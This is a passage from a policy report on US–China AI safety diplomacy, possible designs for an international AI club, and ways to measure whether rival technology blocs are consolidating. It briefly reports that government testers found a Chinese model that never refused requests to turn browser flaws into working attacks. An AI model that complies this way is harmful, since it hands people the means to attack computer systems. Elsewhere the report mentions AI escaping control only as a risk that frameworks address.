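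The summit on November 19 produced two statements of principle. Trump said he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but he described the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small battle would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither government appears to have published a text that shows which version the leaders agreed to.

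After six months, the talks had produced a dialogue, a channel of uncertain status and two undefined principles, but no shared test, limit on any model or way to check either side's promises. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts still valued the September steps because regular contact between officials can stop problems from escalating. That seems fair, since the 2024 talks in Geneva had no such follow-up.

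Washington didn't trade away its November chip rule in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that the rule had curtailed China's remote access to chips. This makes the rule look somewhat more like a security measure and less like something to bargain with, though Washington could still trade it away in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami.

### APEC and the Manchester Compact

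The Shenzhen talks took place alongside a summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. APEC has an unusual advantage for discussing AI because the United States, China and Taiwan are all members. It is also a convenient place for Trump and Xi to meet. But it is poorly suited to writing global rules, because the EU, Britain, India and Brazil are not members and its commitments are voluntary.

The G20 group of large economies covers more of the countries that matter, and its members include China, the United States, the EU, India, Brazil and South Africa. Britain will hold its presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the idea on November 30, 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Because the G20 already has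 a set membership, Britain wouldn't have to decide whom to invite, as it had to for Bletchley.

The proposal has no published text yet. The G20 works by consensus, its declarations aren't binding, and the United States boycotted its 2025 summit in Johannesburg. Washington might accept the part on human oversight, since Trump has reportedly agreed to something similar with Xi. Disclosing incidents would also build on the channel the two governments have announced. Independent checks are much less likely to be accepted, because they would let outsiders judge American and Chinese models.

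The G20 also leaves out the Netherlands and Taiwan, which are essential to making advanced chips, and swing states such as Malaysia and Kazakhstan. A compact could give a club its minimum safety standards, but it couldn't control chip exports.

### What binds Chinese developers at home

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris and brings together universities, state research centres and laboratories. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. It mainly represents China abroad. Singer and colleagues found that it didn't test models itself and that its relationship with the government was unclear, though its leaders credibly claimed official support.

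Several of its members do test models. Some of their tests check for dangers that Western institutes also study, such as models giving advice on making dangerous chemicals. Others check for answers that would damage China's national image.

The Chinese government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, covers the risks that a safety club would care about most. It warns that AI could escape human control or help people make weapons, and it recommends that developers grade risks and take precautions accordingly. However, the framework is guidance, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

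| Chinese measure | What it covers | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim rules on generative AI, 2023 | Security assessments and registration for many public services in mainland China | Yes |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Marks on AI-generated content | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Weapons, loss of control and other risks | No |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework, 2025 | Tests for extreme risks before release | Only those that adopt it |
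| CnAISDA, 2025 | Research and representation abroad | No |

China's binding 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers that offer none there. Officials check mostly for illegal or politically sensitive content. A company could therefore comply with Chinese law and still publish model weights that help criminals abroad.

Company promises haven't closed this gap. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set that December. But two years later, US government testers asked Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, and it never refused.

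The United States can't easily demand more, because its own federal testing programme is voluntary. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay republished by a Geneva security institute, notes that the June executive order lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release but rejects compulsory approval. A safety condition requiring a national testing law would exclude the United States as well as China.

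### Ozone and missiles

Two agreements from 1987 show how differently China can respond to rules others wrote. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal group of countries that limit exports of missiles and their parts.

The Montreal Protocol was a club that penalized non-members. Its members had to stop buying ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members in 1990, and later stopped selling to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. China, which was rapidly expanding its refrigerator industry, stayed out at first, as did India. Both wanted rich countries to pay for the switch to safer chemicals, since rich countries had caused most of the damage.

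In June 1990, the members created a fund with $160 million for its first three years, and promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined a year later and India the year after that. The fund probably made the difference, because the trade limits had been in the treaty since 1987 and neither country had joined. But the ban on imports from non-members had only just taken effect, so it may have helped too. Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the targets and half the seats on the fund's governing committee.

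China later had a serious lapse. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again. Air monitors in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The scientists didn't need Beijing's permission to take those measurements. AI has no equivalent, because a secret training run doesn't release a gas that neighboring countries can detect.

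Money would also have less effect on China now. In 1990 it was a poor country that needed foreign chemical technology, but today its AI developers are a few months behind the frontier. China might value a vote on the rules more than a subsidy. A fund might still bring Ethiopia or Zambia into an AI club by paying for testing agencies.

The missile regime offered China neither money nor a vote. In 1991, the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over transfers of missile technology to Pakistan. China promised to follow the regime's guidelines, and Washington lifted the sanctions in 1992. It imposed new ones in 1993 over further transfers, then lifted those in 1994 after China made another promise. In 2002, China published export controls similar to the regime's own list.

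China applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members, who decide by consensus, didn't admit it. Washington argued that Chinese companies were still supplying missile technology to other countries. The refusal wasn't simply a matter of alliances, since this objection was about conduct and the regime had admitted Russia in 1995. Still, China had changed its laws without getting the membership it wanted.

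The sanctions had some effect, since China stopped selling complete missiles of the kind in dispute. But the United States was still penalising Chinese suppliers of Pakistan's missile programme in 2024. China had promised to follow the 1987 guidelines but didn't consider itself bound by later changes, which it had no part in making. A similar refusal to accept changes would be a serious problem for AI, where testers may have to revise their methods several times a year.

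### Four ways to include China

Bucknall and colleagues found two areas of technical work that rivals could share with relatively little risk. One is verification, or ways to check claims about chips, training or models without revealing secrets. The other is shared protocols, such as agreed steps for running a test or reporting an accident. The designs below would need different amounts of this work.

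| Design | What China would get | What others would have to verify | Least risky joint work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | A vote and the club's technology | Large training runs, tests before release, security of weights, use of chips | Verification methods |
| Observer status | A place at meetings | Very little | Test methods already in public, trials on open-weight models |
| Entry by conduct alone | Technology, but no vote | Every condition that earns access | Audit methods, tamper-resistant chip records |
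| Narrow agreement beside separate clubs | The same promises from the United States | Tests for a few dangers, incident reports | Alert procedures, verification methods |

Full membership for China would cover the most risk but require the most trust. Members would have to know that China had declared its large training runs and wasn't passing the club's chips to its army. If the club worked by consensus, China could also block new rules, as the United States could. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems anywhere near accepting such an arrangement.

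Observer status would be easy to grant. CnAISDA could attend meetings of the safety institutes' network, run the same tests on the same open-weight model, and compare results. Each side would learn how the other works without handing over a closed model. WAICO also allows observers, so Western institutes could ask for observer status there in return. But observers make no commitments, and China might not want to attend meetings where others make the decisions.

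Entry by conduct would let China, or a single Chinese company, earn access by meeting published conditions. Under a similar rule in the Montreal Protocol, members could trade with a non-member if they decided that it fully complied with the limits and had supplied the data to prove it. The missile regime shows the risk of letting one rival effectively judge the other. An AI version would need outside auditors and a written promise of access for those who pass the audit, though probably not to the weights of the most dangerous models.

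A narrow agreement would leave the technology clubs as they are. The United States would keep its chip controls and China would keep WAICO, but both would apply the same rules to a few catastrophic risks. The GCSP essay lists these risks as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that escapes control. It suggests covering models trained above a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations, testing them before release, and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours.

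It also argues that the major powers are starting to agree on these risks, and cites a Chinese standards framework with a separate tier for models near 10^26 operations. This is useful evidence of similar concerns, but many of the measures the paper cites are voluntary. Mass manipulation would probably be the hardest of the four risks to include, because Beijing might define it to cover political speech that Western governments protect. An agreement on pathogens and attacks on infrastructure would be easier to write.

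The checks would be narrower too. Each side could test the other's open-weight models without permission. For closed models, each government might at first have to trust the other's test reports while researchers worked on better methods. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, while they were still rivals. Each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to try out ways of checking a treaty, but kept its own weapon designs secret.

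A narrow agreement could also change the choice for countries in between. In the small model, an exclusivity rule led the lukewarm country to choose China, by 6 to 4, and stop testing. If China required the same tests of countries that bought its technology, testing would subtract 2 from the value of either option, leaving both worth 4. The country would then keep testing whichever side it chose, so it might still choose China, but not to avoid the tests.

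Open-weight models would be the hardest part, because Beijing would have to stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of models that failed a test, and Washington would have to stop American ones. Beijing has at least considered limiting the release of its best models abroad, but Trump said in Shenzhen that he wouldn't allow strong regulation.

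## How to measure whether blocs are consolidating

Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, has built a national language model on Alibaba's Qwen, and is considering an invitation to join WAICO. Whether it looks like part of an American bloc depends on which of these ties one counts. Consolidation involves memberships, technology, rules and how hard it is to leave, so measuring it takes several indicators. Most of them would have to move the same way for several years to show that blocs are consolidating.

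### Counting members

The easiest measure is the number of countries that appear on the published lists of signatories for both Pax Silica and WAICO. If the blocs had fully consolidated, that number would be zero. At present it is one, Kazakhstan. The latest totals are 25 signatories for Pax Silica, according to ITIF, and 38 for WAICO, according to EconoTimes.

One of Pax Silica's 25 signatories is the EU, on whose behalf the European Commission signed. A consistent count of countries can either leave the EU out and include only the countries that signed for themselves, or treat the EU's signature as covering all 27 member states. The second method gives a range because the fullest list used here omits four of the 25 signatories, some of which may be EU members.

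| | EU left out | EU counted as 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in Pax Silica | 24 | 42 to 46 |
| Countries in WAICO | 38 | 38 |
| Countries in both | 1 | 1 |
| Countries in at least one | 61 | 79 to 83 |
| Countries in neither, out of 193 | 132 | 110 to 114 |
| Expected in both, if membership were random | 4.7 | 8.3 to 9.1 |

Leaving the EU out seems better because Germany, Greece and others signed separately, which suggests that governments don't regard the Commission's signature as a substitute for their own.

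The last row assumes that each group drew its members at random from the UN's 193 members. WAICO includes 38 of the 193, or about 20 percent, so the expected overlap with Pax Silica's 24 countries is 4.7. Random draws would produce an overlap of one or zero only about 3 percent of the time. Public lists of Pax Silica's members differ by a name or two, but adding two countries would raise the expected overlap only to 5.1.

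This makes the separation look more striking than it is, because old alliances largely determined which countries would join which group. Hardly anyone expected NATO's 32 members or the four Pacific countries with US defence treaties (Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines) to join WAICO, and none is known to have done so. Excluding these 36 countries leaves 157, including all of WAICO's members and between 8 and 12 of Pax Silica's. The expected overlap then falls to between 1.9 and 2.9, and a lottery would produce an overlap of one or none between 16 and 38 percent of the time, so an overlap of one is unremarkable.

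Region also affects which group a country joins. Ten of WAICO's first 29 signatories were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), while Pax Silica has no known African member. If Washington never invited signatories such as Kenya and Ethiopia to join Pax Silica, their absence from it doesn't show that they chose China over the United States.

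Changes in the overlap will be more informative than its present size. In a reply to parliament on September 9, less than four weeks after the American draft letter leaked, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) confirmed the WAICO invitation and promised to consider it alongside the country's wider dealings with China. The ministry added that ASEAN had no position on either organisation. The overlap will double if Singapore accepts, and disappear if Singapore declines and Kazakhstan leaves one of its groups.

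A count of members can also mislead because it gives Dominica the same weight as China. Weighting countries by their computing power wouldn't help much, since the United States and China would then determine nearly the whole result. The number of countries in neither group is a useful check. It is 132, more than two-thirds of the world's states.

### Exclusivity rules

Another measure is the number of official restrictions that stop a country from joining, buying from or selling to the other side. The sources are treaties, declarations, export regulations and, where governments publish them, supply contracts. Each restriction can be graded as informal pressure, a written rule or an enforced rule. If blocs were consolidating, written and enforced rules would increase on both sides.

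Pax Silica is still at the first grade. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reports that at a briefing in December 2025, its American architect gave few details about what members must do and didn't directly answer a question about curbing exports to China. The leaked letter of August 2026 would have counted as a written rule if Washington had issued it publicly. The San Francisco Declaration in November didn't go that far and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

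The US Commerce Department's November 2026 chip export rule on data centres with Chinese customers is written and binding. On the Chinese side, no reported WAICO text bars members from using American technology.

This measure misses private threats, which leave no text to count. It can also overstate consolidation, because a government may waive its own strict rules, as the United States has done by allowing sales of some advanced chips to China.

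### Chips, data centres and models

To measure consolidation in chips, researchers could add up the computing power of all the AI chips in each country and calculate what share comes from American designers and what share from Chinese ones. If two blocs had formed, some countries would get nearly all their computing power from American designs, others would get nearly all of it from Chinese designs, and few would fall in between. The best sources are Epoch AI's records of large data centres, customs statistics and company accounts.

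The billing locations in company accounts can be a poor guide to where chips go. In Nvidia's 2025 financial year, customers billed in Singapore provided 18 percent of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2 percent.

The shares could mislead even if they were accurate. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia and probably has few to spare for export, so almost every country outside China, including most WAICO members, would currently appear to be in the US bloc. That would reflect a shortage of alternatives rather than loyalty. The measure will become much more useful once Huawei can export enough chips to give countries a real choice.

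A useful dataset would also record who owns each data centre. If relations with Washington deteriorate, a ministry in Kuala Lumpur may immediately lose access to Nvidia chips it rents from an American company. It can keep using Nvidia chips it rents from a Malaysian company, at least until they need replacing.

Ownership partly determines how difficult it is to leave a bloc, and that difficulty is the hardest part of consolidation to measure. Ideally, researchers would record the time and money spent on actual moves, such as a tax office transferring its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Nobody appears to publish such figures by country. The length of supply contracts would be a rough substitute, but most contracts are secret.

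For models, the most useful figure would be the share of organisations in each country that use both American and Chinese ones, which would fall if blocs were forming. The available download and traffic data show that Chinese models have spread widely, including to Singapore, but not whether the same users also run American models. A survey of companies could measure that overlap. Even if the share fell, the cause might have nothing to do with clubs, as with DeepSeek's popularity in Belarus.

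### Votes at the United Nations

Political scientists often measure how close two countries are by the share of UN votes on which they agree. For AI, one would use the UN's published voting records to calculate this share for every pair of countries, then compare pairs within Pax Silica or WAICO with pairs that have one country in each. If the two groups were blocs, agreement would be high within each group and low between them.

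There are few votes to count. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March and a Chinese one on capacity-building in July, both without a vote. Each government co-sponsored the other's text. Such agreement is real, but diplomats usually reach it by removing the points the two sides would dispute.

A vote in February 2026 was more revealing. The Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia. This suggests that Washington doesn't lead a disciplined bloc on AI governance, since its allies could easily have voted with it. However, supporting a panel of scientists requires almost no sacrifice from a government, so the vote is weak evidence of what the same allies would do about chips.

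### Standards, joint tests and audits

Technical standards determine whether a product approved on one side can work on the other. One measure of consolidation is how many national AI standards adopt the international text and how many conflict with it. Rival blocs would have pairs of standards that no single product could meet. American and Chinese experts currently sit on the same main international committee for AI standards.

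WAICO's work on harmonising standards could bring countries closer together if it adopted international standards. Singapore has also tried to keep a common standards process going. IMDA's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a meeting of standard-setters, policymakers and companies to discuss gaps in AI standards. Attendance lists from such meetings would be an easy way to track consolidation, if organisers published them.

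Official standards can make blocs look less consolidated than they are, because much of what ties a country to one supplier isn't in them. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips generally use its CUDA software, which no standards committee adopted and which Huawei's chips don't run directly. Statements of principle, such as those Turobov compared, are even less useful, since governments can share principles and still demand incompatible tests. The coding of founding texts in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* would be more informative if someone repeated it each year on the rules members actually apply.

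Joint testing can be measured by the number of exercises in which official bodies from both groups apply the same method to the same model. Kenya, now in WAICO, has tested models with Singapore and Japan, which are in Pax Silica. No such exercise between the American and Chinese governments is publicly known.

Researchers do work together across that divide. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) from Beijing and Cambridge, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the French nonprofit SaferAI, among others. They want countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that others can compare and review the results. But writing a report together is much easier than testing a closed model together, so an indicator that treated the two alike would exaggerate cooperation.

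Recognition of audits would be stronger evidence, because a government that accepts another's audit gives up the chance to check for itself. Pax Silica has 23 members that are not in WAICO, and WAICO has 37 that are not in Pax Silica, so 851 pairs with one country from each group could sign a recognition agreement. None appears to have signed one for frontier AI.

Most countries have no audits to recognise, so that zero may not be a sign of blocs. Qiao and colleagues assessed the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 31, 2026. Most did fairly well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Counting recognition agreements within each group as well would help distinguish blocs from immature audit systems. If Japan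 and Australia start accepting each other's audits while nobody accepts Brazil's, that would be much clearer evidence of blocs.

### How economists measure fragmentation in trade

Economists have studied a similar problem for goods and investment. The best-known study is *Changing Global Linkages*, which Gita Gopinath, then second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), published in 2024 with Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, Andrea Presbitero and Petia Topalova. The study sorted countries into three groups. The US-leaning bloc was built around the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The China-leaning bloc consisted of China, Russia and a few states that had sided with Russia in UN votes on Ukraine. All other countries were classed as nonaligned.

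They then compared trade between the two blocs with trade inside them, before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A raw comparison would be misleading because large, rich or neighbouring countries trade more with each other anyway. Economists deal with this through a "gravity" model, which in simplified form is:

trade from *i* to *j* at time *t* = exp(exporter *i* at *t* + importer *j* at *t* + pair *ij* + *β* × between × after)

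The exporter and importer terms account for anything that changes a country's trade with everyone, such as a recession in Germany. The pair term accounts for anything permanent about two countries, such as the distance between them or a shared language. "Between" is 1 if the countries are in opposite blocs and 0 if they are in the same one, while "after" is 1 for dates after the invasion. Pairs that include a nonaligned country get a separate term. The coefficient *β* measures the extra change in trade between the blocs. A *β* of −0.128, for example, means a fall of 12 percent.

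Gopinath and her colleagues found that trade between the blocs had fallen by about 12 percent, and foreign direct investment by about 20 percent, relative to flows within them. Trade between the blocs can fall in relative terms even while it grows. For example, if trade within the blocs rises from 100 to 120 and trade between them rises from 100 to 105.6, the relative decline is 12 percent.

The result also depends on which countries are put in each bloc. In 2023, economists at the World Trade Organization grouped countries into hypothetical blocs by their UN voting and estimated that trade between the blocs had grown 4 to 6 percent more slowly than trade within them. They also used a different period, so the grouping doesn't explain the whole gap between estimates, but anyone applying the method to AI should try several groupings.

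Direct trade between two blocs can shrink while each still depends on the other through nonaligned countries such as Mexico and Vietnam, which economists call connector countries. China's share of American imports fell from about 22 percent in 2017 to about 14 percent in 2023. Over the same years, countries that sold more to the United States tended to buy more from China and receive more Chinese investment.

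### Whether the method can work for AI

Trade data could work reasonably well for AI servers and chips, because customs officers record them every month. But the customs category for computer parts mixes AI chips with ordinary graphics cards. The exporting country can also be misleading. An American chip might be made in Taiwan, fitted into a server in Mexico and installed in Brazil, and the data would show the last step as trade between Mexico and Brazil. Researchers would need to sort the goods by who designed the chip.

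Investment in data centres is harder to measure because commercial databases record announced projects, many of which companies later shrink or cancel. Kazakhstan's planned $10 billion site would appear in them as a large American investment long before anyone had installed a chip.

Trade in AI services is even harder to measure. When a Kenyan company pays for an American model, the money may go to a subsidiary in Ireland, and trade statistics count it under computer services, along with website design. If the company downloads a Chinese model instead, it pays nothing, so the most important Chinese export in this field hardly appears in trade data. A gravity model of AI services would therefore exaggerate dependence on the United States. To correct this, researchers would need records of AI model use from cloud companies, which have commercial reasons to keep them private.

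Researchers should also fix the groups in advance, for example from UN votes before 2022. If they sorted countries by club membership instead, they might find that Pax Silica's members buy more American chips only because countries that already bought many of them were more eager to join.

AI has connector countries too, such as Malaysia, whose data centres rented American chips to Chinese companies. A fall in direct chip sales to China would therefore have overstated the separation between the two sides. If Malaysian data centres lose their Chinese customers in 2027 because of the November rule, and direct sales to China don't recover, the two sides will have lost one of their main links, unless those customers move to data centres in another country.

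### Separating a club's effect from the rivalry behind it

Even a clear split wouldn't show that clubs had caused it. The United States and China were already moving apart, and the distrust that leads a government to join a club may lead it to change suppliers anyway.

Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022, more than three years before Pax Silica began. The fall in trade that Gopinath and her colleagues measured came before either AI group existed, so neither group can have caused it. Any study of clubs should first project these older trends forward and then look for a change from them, allowing for governments that adjust before they join.

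Comparing similar countries inside and outside a club helps separate the club's effect from other causes. The Philippines joined Pax Silica in 2026, while Thailand belongs to neither group. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese equipment's share of new AI servers was 20 percent in both countries before then, and that a year later it was 10 percent in the Philippines and 14 percent in Thailand. Thailand's 6-point fall suggests how far the share would have fallen in the Philippines without the club, so the club would account for about 4 points of the 10-point fall there.

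Some of those 4 points may come from the Philippines' closer relations with Washington, which affect purchases of all kinds. To estimate how many, researchers can look at a sector without a club, such as buses. If the Chinese share of new buses fell by 3 points more in the Philippines than in Thailand, only about 1 point would be left to attribute to Pax Silica.

A new export licensing rule could distort the comparison. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Thailand, but the new requirement doesn't cover the Philippines. If Thai companies buy more Chinese servers as a result, the gap between the two countries will widen, and Pax Silica will look more effective than it is. Researchers could use only data from before that date, but they would then have only a few months of it.

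The sample is also small. Pax Silica has 24 member countries, most of which joined in 2026, and few closely resemble any non-member. With so little data, researchers could distinguish only a very large effect from ordinary fluctuations in chip orders. A formal exclusivity rule would help by giving researchers a precise date and a list of countries under pressure.

### Readings in December 2026

In the table, "yes" means that a reading is what blocs would produce, whether or not a club caused it.

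| Measure | Latest reading | Points to consolidation? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership overlap | 1 of 61 countries in both groups; 132 in neither | Weakly |
| Exclusivity rules on membership | Leaked American draft; no published rule in either group | No |
| Exclusivity rules on chips | American licences for data centres with large Chinese customers | Yes |
| Chip and data-centre suppliers | No complete count by country | Lacks data |
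| Model use | Chinese models widespread, including in a Pax Silica member; no count of users of both | No, on partial data |
| Cost of leaving | No known departures from either group; no published switching costs | Lacks data |
| UN votes on AI | American allies voted with China on the scientific panel, 117 to 2 | No |
| Technical standards | Both sides on the same main committee; no known WAICO standard that conflicts | No |
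| Joint testing | Kenya with Singapore and Japan; no known American–Chinese government test | Mixed |
| Recognition of audits | No known agreement across the divide; few audits to recognise | Lacks data |
| General trade and investment | Down about 12 and 20 percent between blocs, relative to flows within them, in the 2024 IMF study | Yes, but from before the clubs |
| Trade in AI goods and services | No comparable estimate | Lacks data |
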